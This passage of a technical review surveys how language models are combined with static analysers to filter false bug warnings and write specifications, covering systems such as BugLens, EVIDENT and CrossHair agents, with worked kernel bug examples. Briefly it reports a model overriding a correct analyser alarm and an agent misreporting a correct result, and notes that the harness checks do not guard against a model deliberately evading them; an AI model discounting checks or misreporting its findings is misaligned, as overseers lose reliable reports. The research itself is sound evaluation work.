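| SonarQube, Tomcat | 15% | 85% | 91% | 38% | 99% |

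On the last set, where most warnings were real, o4-mini was right 91% of the time but removed only 38% of the false alarms. On the second set, its F1 score for recognising false alarms was 0.72, lower than the 0.76 it would have scored by labelling every warning a false alarm.

The sets also differ in which rules triggered the warnings. Three quarters of the first set concern missing comments, and o4-mini judged 101 of those 105 correctly. In the second set, it was right on only 21 of 45 warnings about the "Law of Demeter", a design rule that limits which other objects a piece of code may use directly. The strong result on the first set is therefore weak evidence of how well o4-mini judges other kinds of warning.

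Deshapriya and colleagues found the same problem in earlier studies. One system reached an F1 score of 98.9% for recognising real bugs on a test where about 85% of the warnings were real. Calling every warning real would have scored about 92%. In an early test on three operating systems, LLM4SA reportedly kept all the real bugs, but there were only 13 among the 749 warnings.

The 2025 results for LLM4PFA have a similar gap. It removed 86% of the false alarms about buffer overflows and 96% of those about memory used after it was freed. None of the warnings in either category pointed to a real bug, so a filter that dismissed them all would have scored 100%.

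The comparison with older systems such as LineVul also needs care, because the Tencent study used versions trained on existing benchmark datasets, not on Tencent's own code. When Deshapriya and colleagues trained conventional classifiers on their own warnings, some did better than the language models, mainly on the last three sets. A company with plenty of labelled warnings may therefore not need an LLM for this task.

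The share of real bugs also affects what a filter's output looks like in daily use. Suppose Tencent's analyser produces 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are real, and LLM4PFA with Claude makes errors at the same rates as in the study:

| | Real bugs | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 88 | 54 | 142 |
| Dismissed | 12 | 846 | 858 |

Only 62% of the warnings that developers still see are real, compared with 83% in the study. Of the dismissed warnings, 98.6% are false, compared with 96% in the study, but the filter still dismisses 12% of the real bugs. If nobody checked the dismissed warnings, the company would save 143 to 286 hours and miss 12 bugs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those bugs could do.

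When real bugs are rare, a test may also contain too few of them to measure recall well. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) reports changes to CodeQL's rules that removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept 7 of 8 real bugs. That is a recall of 87.5%, but missing one more bug would have lowered it to 75%. Recall is steadier when measured on Tencent's 105 real bugs, though Claude's 88% is only about three bugs short of the 90% that companies expect.

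## Letting the analyser decide: from LLift to EVIDENT

One possible run of the program in which the error occurs is enough to confirm a warning, but dismissing the warning requires ruling out the error in every possible run. The Tencent filters dismissed real bugs because a model, or a solver working from a model's translation, ruled out runs that could happen.

As with the PHP flaws, code that triggers the error is good evidence that a bug is real. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber (2026) had an LLM write programs meant to trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real flaw. Failing to find such a program is only weak evidence that there is no bug. A written explanation of why the bug cannot happen is also weak evidence, because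 it may leave out a run that triggers the bug.

A sound static analysis does cover every run, but analysers precise enough to dismiss these warnings can't handle code as large as the Linux kernel. Since 2023, Haonan Li of the University of California, Riverside, and various co-authors have built three systems that use LLMs to address this problem. In the first two, LLift and BugLens, the model decides whether to dismiss a warning. In the third, EVIDENT, the model prepares the code and a static analyser makes that decision.

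### Two systems in which the model gave the verdict

LLift looks for variables that a program reads before giving them a value. An older analyser, UBITect, had reported about 140,000 possible cases in the Linux kernel, most of them false alarms. It then examined each one by symbolic execution, which follows individual paths through the code and collects the conditions that each path requires. On about 40% of the cases, this step ran out of time or memory. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, gave a sample of these to GPT-4. One of the undecided cases looked roughly like this:

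```c
unsigned int a, b, c, d;
if (sscanf(str, "%u.%u.%u.%u", &a, &b, &c, &d) >= 4)
    use(a, b, c, d);
```

The function `sscanf` reads numbers from text and returns how many it found. The program uses the four variables only if `sscanf` found all four, so the warning is a false alarm. Symbolic execution got stuck in the loops inside `sscanf`, whereas GPT-4 can draw on general knowledge of this common function. LLift has the model find the condition that must hold before the variables are used, then decide whether they are certain to have values when it holds. If the model is unsure, it should answer that they may lack values, and LLift then keeps the warning.

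LLift reported 26 of 1,000 undecided cases as bugs, and 13 of these were real. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection*, add that kernel developers confirmed four of them and said the rest would happen only in theory, typically after a hardware fault.

The evidence that LLift missed no real bugs was weak, because the 300 cases used to measure recall contained only five. LLift also recognised all 52 bugs that UBITect had already confirmed, but those were easy because no condition guarded the use of the variable.

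BugLens (2025) deals with value flows, such as a number from a user's request that ends up as an array index. It first asks the model what damage an attacker could do by choosing the value freely, and then whether any checks along the way prevent this. In *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 251 warnings from the analyser Suture, 24 of which were real bugs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens dismissed 218 of the 227 false alarms and kept all 24 bugs, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed four of the 24 bugs.

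Other models did much worse at keeping real bugs. On 120 warnings with 22 real bugs, o3-mini missed none and GPT-4.1 missed one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 12 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 13. When asked a plain question instead, Claude had missed only one bug, though it kept 51 of the 98 false alarms. Li and Pei (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, suspect that models become overconfident once they find something that looks like a safety check. Their example is a function that is supposed to keep a number within the size of an array:

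```c
if (config && num > ARR_SIZE)
    num = ARR_SIZE;
```

The code limits `num` only when `config` is set. A model may find the comparison with the array size but overlook this condition. Li and Pei suggested that an LLM could select the relevant code and leave the reasoning about conditions to a formal tool. EVIDENT takes a similar approach.

### A negative number that becomes 17

A bug in an Android audio driver shows how easily a check can mislead. In simplified form, the driver contained this code:

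```c
long requested = ucontrol->value.integer.value[0];
if (requested > 16)
    return -EINVAL;
int n = requested;
for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
    lsm_app_type_cfg[j].app_type = next_value();
```

The first line reads a count from a user's request. The next two lines reject counts above 16, because the array in the last line has 16 elements. On a 64-bit phone, a `long` has 64 bits but an `int` has only 32, so the assignment to `n` discards the upper 32 bits of the number.

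Suppose the request contains −4,294,967,279, which is −(2³² − 17). It is less than 16, so it passes the check. Written in hexadecimal, this is what happens to it:

```text
requested   FFFFFFFF 00000011   (-4,294,967,279)
n                    00000011   (17)
```

The loop then runs 17 times, and the last iteration writes past the end of the array. Other negative numbers produce larger counts, so an attacker can make the loop write much further.

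The bug seems to have come from an attempt to prevent a similar one. The code that Pandey's patch *asoc* replaced had narrowed the number to an `int` before checking it. That order was safe, because the check would have rejected 17, and a negative `n` makes the loop run zero times. Pandey moved the check to the `long` value, which let large negative numbers through. Ahire later fixed this in another patch, also called *asoc*, by rejecting all negative counts.

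An LLM could easily dismiss a warning about the faulty version, perhaps by explaining that the driver rejects any count above 16 before the loop starts, so the index stays inside the array. The driver does reject those counts, and the conclusion seems to follow unless the reader notices that the type changes after the check.

A plausible range of inputs also hides the bug. If a model sets up an analysis with counts from −1,000 to 1,000, the check removes everything above 16, and the negative numbers stay negative when the program narrows them. The analyser would correctly prove that no count in this range causes an error. A negative count can become positive only if it is below −2³¹, about minus two billion, and few people would think of testing that.

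If the count can be any 64-bit number, an analyser can find the bug just by keeping track of ranges:

| Stage | Faulty version | After Ahire's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the request | Any 64-bit number | Any 64-bit number |
| After the check | 16 or less | 0 to 16 |
| After narrowing to 32 bits | Any 32-bit number | 0 to 16 |
| Index `j` in the loop | 0 to about 2 billion | 0 to 15 |

The analyser raises an alarm on the faulty version and can prove the repaired one safe. It doesn't need the specific number an attacker would send.

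### How EVIDENT divides the work

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, published in June 2026 and revised in October, introduced EVIDENT. Its LLM writes a small C program, called a harness, around the suspect code. Nobody runs the harness. Its purpose is to give a precise analyser something much smaller than the whole kernel to work on. EVIDENT handles each warning as follows:

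1. An ordinary program extracts the reported value flow and the chain of function calls leading to the suspect line. Any function in the chain is a possible starting point.
2. The LLM chooses a starting point and writes a harness that creates the objects this function needs and then calls it. The model can look up definitions in the kernel source.
3. For each number that the harness supplies, the LLM must use a helper called `abstract_value`, which stands for every value that the number's C type allows.
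4. EVIDENT combines the harness with the real driver code and runs three validation checks. If one fails, the LLM gets the error message and a limited number of attempts to repair the harness.
5. Eva, a sound static analyser for C from the Frama-C toolkit, examines the result. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness has passed validation and Eva rules out the reported error.

EVIDENT keeps the warning if Eva finds that the error is still possible. It also keeps the warning, but marks it "unresolved", if no harness passes validation or Eva produces no usable result.

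For the audio driver, the central part of a harness might look like this:

```c
for (int k = 0; k < 128; k++)
    u.value.integer.value[k] =
        abstract_value(u.value.integer.value[k]);
put_cfg(&kctl, &u);
```

The request has room for 128 numbers, and each can be any `long`. The last line calls the driver function, whose name is shortened here. The LLM also has to build the object `kctl` and connect it to the data that the driver expects. Much of the information needed for this is in other modules, so the LLM still has to understand cross-module dependencies. But it no longer has to work out what those dependencies imply for the bug, or translate the program's conditions as in LLM4PFA, because Eva analyses the original code.

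The harness can start at the driver rather than where the user's request enters the kernel. It then skips any checks made by earlier functions, so Eva analyses some inputs that the real program would have rejected. This can make EVIDENT keep a false alarm, but it cannot make it miss a bug.

### Three mistakes and the checks that catch them

Even a perfect analyser can miss a bug if the harness is faulty, so each validation check targets a type of mistake that LLMs made while writing harnesses.

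In one harness, the LLM correctly gave an index its full range but then added these lines before calling the driver:

```c
if (ucontrol.id.index >= MAX_CHANNELS)
    return 0;
```

This removes the out-of-range values that the warning is about, even though it looks like careful programming. The input-range check compares the possible values Eva computes for each input just after its creation with those just before the call. If any value has disappeared in between, the harness fails. Restrictions inside the driver come later and are allowed, since they are part of the real program.

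Another harness had to supply an object containing a number called `shift`, which the driver reads. The real object has other fields before `shift`, but the LLM built one with only that field. The driver read from the usual position of `shift`, which was past the end of the smaller object. Eva reported an invalid access there and could not continue, so it never reached the suspect line and raised no alarm there. The sink-reachability check therefore requires Eva to reach the suspect line, known as the sink.

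In a third harness, the LLM left a pointer to a transfer function empty. The driver has a fallback for this case, so Eva still reached the suspect line, but by a route that skipped part of the reported value flow. The harness passed the first two checks, but the path-reachability check rejected it because Eva could not reach an intermediate point in that flow yet could reach a later one.

Passing all three checks doesn't prove that a harness is faithful to the original program. The path check confirms that Eva can reach the reported points, but not that a single run visits them in order or carries the value from one to the next. The LLM also sets up the objects and the connections between them, so if a bug needs a list with two records and the LLM builds a list with one, the harness might pass every check and still hide the bug. The checks are also not designed to stop a model that deliberately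 evades them.

### Results on 200 Android warnings

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. For comparison, they ran BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the whole kernel source. Both leave the verdict to the model. One version of Codex also had instructions to put avoiding missed bugs first. The main results are majority outcomes over three runs per warning:

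| Model | System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missed bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
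| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

EVIDENT dismissed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the systems that let the model decide were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate, but they dismissed 27.5% to 45.0% of the confirmed bugs.

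Accuracy favours those systems because it treats a missed bug as no worse than a false alarm. With GPT-5.5, BugLens dismissed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but missed 14 bugs. At the 10 to 20 minutes per warning reported at Tencent, checking those 25 would take about four to eight hours, and few kernel developers would accept 14 missed memory errors to save that time.

EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 leaves 98 warnings, of which 41% are real bugs. BugLens leaves 59, and its share of real bugs is only slightly higher, at 44%.

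The extra instructions for Codex were worthwhile because they cut missed bugs from 18 to 11, while Codex dismissed only one fewer false alarm. But 11 missed bugs out of 40 is still far too many for a filter if nobody checks what it rejects.

BugLens missed no bugs in Suture's warnings with o3-mini in 2025 but missed 14 here with the newer GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that newer models are worse at the task, because the two tests count bugs differently. In 2025, a warning had to describe a security problem to count as real. In 2026, it was enough that the reported error could occur, so the researchers switched off the part of BugLens that judges security impact.

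The labels may also be incomplete. In the 2025 study, the four bugs that human reviewers had dismissed were found only because BugLens kept them and somebody checked again. A bug that both BugLens and the reviewers had dismissed would have gone unnoticed. EVIDENT rediscovered a confirmed vulnerability that both LLM-based filtering and manual review had overlooked.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT cost about $0.50 per attempt, compared with $1.20 for Codex. EVIDENT took about 10 minutes per warning, mostly for Eva's analysis, but it can process warnings in parallel.

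### Two false alarms that were hard to judge by reading

In one of the 200 cases, the suspect operation was about 100 lines below the condition that guarded it, in a function of about 400 lines. Part of the condition called a helper function that the source code defines twice:

```c
#if IS_ENABLED(CONFIG_USE_Q6_32CH_SUPPORT)
bool q6core_use_Q6_32ch_support() { return true; }
#else
bool q6core_use_Q6_32ch_support() { return false; }
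#endif
```

The kernel's build settings determine which definition applies. In this build the option was off, so the helper always returned false and the suspect line was unreachable. A model given only the source could reasonably classify the line as reachable. EVIDENT prepares the driver code with the actual build settings, so Eva analysed only the second definition. An LLM could also use the settings if given them, but it would still have to reason correctly about their effect.

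The other case involved a loop that copies pairs of numbers into two arrays. The driver limits the count to one named constant, and another sets the size of the arrays. Both constants equal 18, so the loop is safe. In BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini identified the need to compare them but never looked up their values and kept the warning.

In EVIDENT, the same model wrote a harness that passed validation after repairs, and Eva dismissed the warning. The model could set up the problem even though it hadn't finished solving it. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 mini dismissed 78 false alarms in EVIDENT but only 28 in BugLens.

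### What zero missed bugs out of 40 can prove

A system that misses 7% of real bugs would have about a 5% chance of catching all of 40 independent bugs, because 0.93⁴⁰ is about 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, EVIDENT's result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. All four models were tested on the same bugs, so the sample is still 40 bugs, not 160.

The 40 bugs may also resemble one another. Suture reported 39 of them, all in two groups of drivers, one for sound and one for i2c, a standard way of connecting chips. The test therefore provides little evidence about other kinds of code. Taking the majority of three runs could also hide a miss in a single run.

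The researchers had developed the validation checks on the same 200 warnings, using harnesses from another model, gpt-5.6-luna. They finalised the checks before testing the four models in the table, so they did not adjust them to those models' mistakes. However, they had already seen the kinds of mistakes models make on these drivers, and unfamiliar code might lead to others. None of this explains the gap with the other systems, which missed between 11 and 18 of the same 40 bugs when using GPT-5.5. That gap is far too large to be chance.

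### Changing who controls what

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers tested four versions with GPT-5.5:

| Version | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM chooses the input values, no validation | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs keep their full range, no validation | 99 | 1 |
| Full range and validation, but the LLM gives the verdict | 98 | 4 |
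| Full EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

Keeping the full range of inputs made the biggest difference. When the LLM could choose the input values, EVIDENT missed nine bugs, and in eight of those cases the LLM had made the range too narrow. Eva's analysis of those harnesses may have been correct, but it covered only the inputs that the LLM had judged likely. The version with LLM-chosen values also had a higher accuracy than the full system (73.5% versus 71.0%), so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it despite the missed bugs.

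Validation prevented only one more miss with GPT-5.5. Results from the other three models support it somewhat better. In six cases with confirmed bugs, these models could not produce a harness that passed validation. Two of the harnesses restricted the inputs, three never reached the suspect line, and one skipped part of the value flow. EVIDENT kept all six warnings as unresolved, but without the checks it might have dismissed some of them.

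In the third version, GPT-5.5 received Eva's results and could also read the kernel source. It dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases it reasoned incorrectly about C's integer behaviour, which also makes the audio bug hard to see. In the fourth, it discounted Eva's alarm because it had itself judged the operation safe. It also dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than Eva had, so letting it make the final decision had no benefit.

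### Why so many false alarms remain

With GPT-5.5, 58 of the 160 false alarms remained. Only one was unresolved. In the other 57 cases, Eva completed its analysis but could not rule out the error. The researchers examined all 58 and found several causes, some of which overlap:

- In 22 cases, the code that Eva analysed contained everything needed to rule out the error, but Eva wasn't precise enough to prove it.
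- In 21 cases, EVIDENT had replaced a function that the driver calls with a simplified model, which left out a guarantee that the real function provides.
- In nine cases, the harness started after a caller's check and so allowed values that the check would have stopped.
- In four cases, the LLM had built an object incorrectly, for example a table without the entry that marks its end.

The other models left more false alarms unresolved: 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 for GLM-5.1 and 44 for GPT-5.4 mini. But when Eva completed its analysis, it dismissed 64% to 68% of the false alarms, regardless of which model wrote the harness. A stronger model mainly produces more usable harnesses, and GPT-5.5 already produced one for almost every warning. An even stronger model might recover some of the missing checks by starting further up the call chain, but most of the remaining cases need a more precise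 analyser or better models of the kernel's functions.

Eva also needs a definition of each error it checks for. The C language defines where an array ends, so Eva can detect an access outside it. For `copy_from_user`, which copies data from a user's program into the kernel, EVIDENT includes a short formal rule that the destination must have room for all the bytes. Without such a rule, Eva could not check that kind of warning, however good the harness was.

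## Having the model write the specifications that a tool needs

Conventional tools often lack rules like EVIDENT's for `copy_from_user` and other facts about a program, such as what a function should return, what a database can contain or which library calls are dangerous. Until recently, people had to write these by hand for each project. A language model can write them instead, and the tool can then apply them across the whole program.

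Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (November 2026). They combined agents running Claude Opus 5.5 with CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python.

### Two branches and a solver

Symbolic execution runs a function on unknown values instead of particular ones. Suppose the instalment shop limits customers to 12 payments:

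```python
def instalment(total_cents, count):
    if count > 12:
        count = 12
    return total_cents // count
```

Tests with counts of 3, 6 and 24 would find nothing wrong. CrossHair instead passes in a placeholder for any whole number and records the condition for each branch:

| Path | Condition | Divisor | Can the divisor be zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit applies | `count > 12` | 12 | No |
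| The limit does not apply | `count <= 12` | `count` | Yes, if `count` is 0 |

For each path, the solver Z3 looks for a value that meets the condition and causes an error. Here it finds 0, which a developer can try.

A crash is easy to recognise, but CrossHair can detect a wrong result only if someone has stated what the right one is. This statement is a contract. It has preconditions, which the inputs must meet, and postconditions, which the result must meet:

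```text
pre:  total_cents >= 0 and count >= 1
post: __return__ >= 0
```

With this contract, CrossHair checks that every caller it analyses passes at least 1 to `instalment`, instead of trying zero inside the function. The guarded call in `checkout.py` would pass, while the unguarded one in `reminders.py` would produce a warning where the check is missing.

### A stand-in for the database

CrossHair could not analyse `reminders.py` if the job read its setting from a database, because it cannot trace a query outside Python. The agents therefore replace database calls with stubs, small functions that supply a value in place of the database.

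If a stub always returned 6, CrossHair would explore only that case. If it could return any number, CrossHair would report many errors that cannot happen. The agents try to avoid both problems by reading the database's definitions and letting the stub return any value those definitions allow.

If the shop's database accepts only positive counts, the nightly job passes. If only the admin service rejects zero, the stub still allows it, and CrossHair reports a crash that the team's unwritten rule prevents.

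Many functions also receive whole database records. A plugin creates each field of a record when the code first reads it. An agent takes the limits for these fields from the project's validation code and web forms.

CrossHair then runs without help from the model. Afterwards, another agent decides whether each violation comes from the program, the contract or the simulated environment. If it attributes a violation to the program, an agent writes a test that tries to reproduce the bug in the unmodified application, and only reproduced bugs count.

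### How far CrossHair got

The researchers tested the system on 11 open-source web applications with about 1.16 million lines of Python, including the chat server Zulip. The agents wrote contracts for 5,406 functions. Granberry and colleagues then measured how many of these CrossHair could execute:

| What CrossHair received besides the contracts | Functions executed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 243 (4.5%) |
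| The start-up code that the project's own tests use | 1,595 (29.5%) |
| The agents' models of the database and other surroundings | 4,394 (81%) |

The fairer comparison is between 81% and 29.5%, since a developer would need to write the start-up code only once. "Executed" is also a weak standard, because a function met it if CrossHair checked a postcondition on at least one path or reported a violation. CrossHair explored every path in only 3.6% of the functions.

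CrossHair reported violations in 2,113 functions, but in 1,843 of them the report was a false alarm or an artefact of the tool. That is 42% of all the functions that count as executed.

CrossHair found 221 bugs that the agents could reproduce. The full system found 1,050, but the agents found the other 829 just by reading the code while they wrote the contracts.

### The same model, asked directly

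For comparison, the researchers had the same model search the same files for bugs without contracts or CrossHair. Four agents read each file, looking respectively for logic errors, edge cases, data problems and poor error handling, and another agent screened their findings. This simpler method produced 1,824 reproduced bugs, far more than the full system. The table shows how the two sets overlap:

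| Found by | Reproduced bugs | Direct search also found | Direct search missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossHair | 221 | 148 | 73 |
| Agents writing contracts | 829 | 590 | 239 |
| Total | 1,050 | 738 | 312 |

The direct search missed a third of the bugs that CrossHair found. The full system missed 1,086 of the bugs that the direct search found, and CrossHair on its own missed 1,676. These figures count functions, so a function counts as an overlap if both methods found a bug in it, even if the bugs were different.

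Most of the bugs that only CrossHair found involve inputs that look harmless. In Zulip, a new password of 108 characters caused a server error, because a library that rates passwords accepts at most 100. CrossHair found a similar problem in the data tool Superset, where this code crashes on the character "²":

```python
if value.isdigit():
    return int(value)
```

Python's `isdigit` accepts a superscript two, but `int` rejects it. A reader could easily overlook this, whereas a solver searches every value the conditions allow, however unlikely.

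The full system missed bugs that produce a wrong result without crashing more often than the direct search did. Of the tests that reproduced the direct search's bugs, 57% showed a wrong output and 29% a crash, compared with 30% and 56% for the full system. CrossHair catches a wrong output only if the contract describes the right one. In the customer-management program django-crm, a postcondition described the right result and exposed a function that was supposed to set a currency's exchange rate to 1 but overwrote a different field because of a typo.

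The agents had noticed 267 of the 312 extra bugs while writing contracts, including 28 of the 73 that CrossHair's symbolic execution found and the direct search missed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model read the code a second time for a different purpose, rather than from symbolic execution. Only CrossHair found the other 45 bugs, about 2% of the 2,136 that the two methods found between them. The agents could trigger 37 of the 45 through the running application.

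The full system cost at least $2,821, while the direct search cost about $712, plus $925 to reproduce its findings. One researcher reviewed 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found each one, and judged 72% of the full system's and 70% of the direct search's to be real. Many of the rest were intended behaviour or could not happen in practice.

### Dangerous calls and past mistakes

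Earlier systems had the model supply narrower kinds of knowledge. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) used it to label where untrusted data enters a Java program and which operations that data must not reach. CodeQL then searched for paths between the two.

One such route is in cron-utils, a library for scheduling tasks. When a user enters an invalid schedule, the library copies the text into an error message and passes it to a Java function that executes any code in the message. CodeQL can trace this route, but its built-in lists lacked the labels it needed, and it found the flaw once GPT-4 supplied them.

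In a test on 120 known vulnerabilities, CodeQL found 27 on its own and 55 as part of IRIS with GPT-4. The full improvement required GPT-4's labels for both untrusted sources and sensitive operations. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's own list of sensitive operations, it found 36. With CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sensitive operations, it found only 24.

On average, about 85% of the routes that IRIS reported in a project did not pass through the known flaw, compared with 90% for CodeQL. Some of these routes may expose real flaws that nobody had recorded. When the researchers checked 50 reports by hand, 27 showed a possible way to attack the program.

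The approach suits flaws that consist of a value flow. *ARQ* (2026) notes that most types of vulnerability in C and C++ require other reasoning, such as tracking when a program frees memory.

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a complete checker, a small program that plugs into a conventional analyser for C. The model works from past repairs to the Linux kernel. One repair added a check after a call to `devm_kzalloc`, which reserves memory and returns a null pointer if it fails. The kernel calls this function more than 7,000 times, and developers had fixed the same mistake at least six times since 2017. From the repair, OpenAI's o3-mini inferred the general mistake and wrote a checker that can scan all the calls without using the model again.

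KNighter tests each checker on the code before and after the repair. The checker must report fewer problems in the repaired code but may still report up to 49, so this requirement is looser than a paired test. The model produced a passing checker for 39 of 61 repairs, at an average cost of about 24 cents per repair.

Checkers based on these repairs and 100 others found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them. In a sample of 90 reports that an LLM had already filtered, 29 (32%) were false alarms. Most came from checkers that failed to account for a condition, such as an earlier check on a pointer.

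LogicScan takes its rules from what most established contracts do, while KNighter takes them from mistakes that somebody has corrected. A correction is better evidence that a rule matters than common practice is, but KNighter can find only repetitions of known mistakes.

The agent in *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) received the public description of a vulnerability and its repair, and wrote a CodeQL query that had to flag only the faulty version of the code. It succeeded for 53.4% of 176 vulnerabilities, compared with 10% for Claude Code alone.

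### Wrong specifications that raise no alarm

A tool applies a wrong specification as consistently as a right one. The consequences depend on the kind of mistake. For the contracts in the CrossHair study, they are:

| Mistake in the contract | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition allows inputs that never occur | False alarm |
| The postcondition demands too much | False alarm |
| The precondition excludes inputs that do occur | A warning at a caller, if CrossHair analyses one that passes such an input |
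| The postcondition demands too little | No warning |

The contract for `instalment` is an example of the last of these mistakes. For a total of 100 cents and 3 payments, the function returns 33, so the customer pays only 99 cents. The contract requires only that the result is not negative, so CrossHair reports no violation. To write a better contract, the agent would have to know that the lender wants the last payment to make up the difference. If the agent relies on the code, its contract will probably describe what the function does, including the function's mistake.

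If the agent writes too strict a precondition for a function that handles web requests, the error can go unnoticed, because the function may have no caller for CrossHair to analyse. Granberry and colleagues acknowledge that weak postconditions hide bugs, but they are too optimistic in treating the agent's other errors as visible ones that lead to false alarms.

The simulated database can also hide bugs, much as the LLM's narrow input ranges did in one version of EVIDENT. The agents took some of the database's limits from web forms, but programs often accept data through other routes that skip the form's checks. A limit copied from a form could therefore exclude the inputs that CrossHair is good at finding.

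Errors in labels can also cause false warnings. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested IRIS, KNighter and nine other tools and agents, including conventional analysers. They sampled 6,442 warnings from real projects and judged 5,896 false. In 3,734 of those (63%), the tool had misjudged the role of some point in the program, for example by treating harmless data as untrusted.

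### Checks that miss what they should report

Even when the rule is correct, the model's code may not implement it correctly. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of 113 rules from Android Lint, the standard analyser for Android apps. One rule warns against giving the random number generator `SecureRandom` a fixed seed, because its output then becomes predictable. A check for this rule has to find calls to `setSeed`, confirm that they are made on a `SecureRandom` object, and work out whether the seed is a constant.

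The table shows the share of checks that passed the original developers' tests. Each model had five attempts per rule, either independent ones or a series in which it saw the error messages from the previous attempt:

| Model | Independent attempts, best prompt | With error messages | With error messages and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 66% | 75% |
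| Kimi K2.7 Code | 49% | 50% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 37% | 50% | 57% |

The documentation helped the models write checks that compiled, but it did not make those checks more likely to be right. Of 441 checks that compiled but failed, 383 (87%) missed something they should have reported, and 212 of these reported nothing. Gemini got another five attempts at its last 16 failures and fixed none.

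The tests may make these errors look more one-sided than they are, because they can detect unwanted reports only on examples that should produce none, and some rules have few such examples. Still, Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency in KNighter. In 207 failed attempts, the checker ran but could not tell the faulty code from the repaired code, and in 173 of those it flagged neither version.

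This kind of failure is easy to overlook. A check for the shop's ADR 14 might flag every call to `settings.write` outside the admin service and still miss the maintenance script, which changes the database directly with SQL. The team would see an empty report and assume everyone was following the rule. KNighter can catch such a check because it has an example of the faulty code, but a team that starts from a written rule has to create that example.

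The 85% is also probably too high for such a team, because the error messages came partly from tests the team would not have. Fakorede and colleagues had removed 35 rules, many because the description left out something the tests required. With the same help, the models' checks passed for only 12% of those rules.

### Valid queries that ask the wrong question

An agent can also query an analyser during an investigation. Suppose it is checking whether the shop's nightly job can reach the division in `instalment`. If the job calls a helper function that calls `instalment`, a search for direct calls between the two finds nothing. The query is valid and its result is correct, but the agent needed to search for chains of calls.

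In *APG*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system to reduce such mistakes. It gives agents 38 ready-made kinds of analysis and a catalogue that explains what the relationships in the program's graphs mean. It also tells them that an empty result means only that the search found no evidence in the area it covered.

Without the catalogue, 68.4% of the agents' queries were invalid, compared with 0.8% in the full system. These figures count only errors of form, such as a reference to a property that does not exist. For three of the 38 kinds of analysis, at least half of the first queries failed to express what the agent wanted to know. The tests used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

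Another option is to give the model less freedom. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared three ways of answering 20 questions about Java programs with the analyser Joern. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, the success rates were:

| What the model does | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Writes the query itself | 43% |
| Fills in a fixed form, which an ordinary program turns into a query | 58% |
| Works as an agent with five analysis tools | 25% |

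The agent sometimes chose a tool that returned a lot of loosely related material and then drew wrong conclusions from it. In other cases it kept gathering information until it ran out of steps, or got the right result and misreported it in the final answer.

The comparison favours the form, because Narasimhan designed the form to cover all 20 questions. A question that did not fit would need a new form. Some of the agent's answers also counted as wrong because of their formatting, and a more lenient count raises the agent's score to 35%.

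All the models Narasimhan tested date from 2024, and newer agents seem to do much better. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' test on 265 known vulnerabilities, the general-purpose agents Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) had higher recall than the specialised systems, including IRIS and KNighter.

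## How models treat true and false evidence from a tool

A language model may accept false results from an analyser or ignore true ones. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured both errors by having models judge the same functions with true notes, false notes or no notes from a static analyser.

### Few mistakes in reading short programs

Liu and Gao first checked whether models misread code, since an analyser could correct such mistakes. They had the model deepseek-chat work out the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, then extracted 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about a program's structure, meaning how control and data flow through it, was wrong. The other 920 claims were about particular runs, and about 10 of them were wrong, for example because the model had miscounted a loop's iterations.

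These programs were easy enough that the model got 98 to 100% of the outputs right. That left few errors to find, and the result may not hold for long functions in C.

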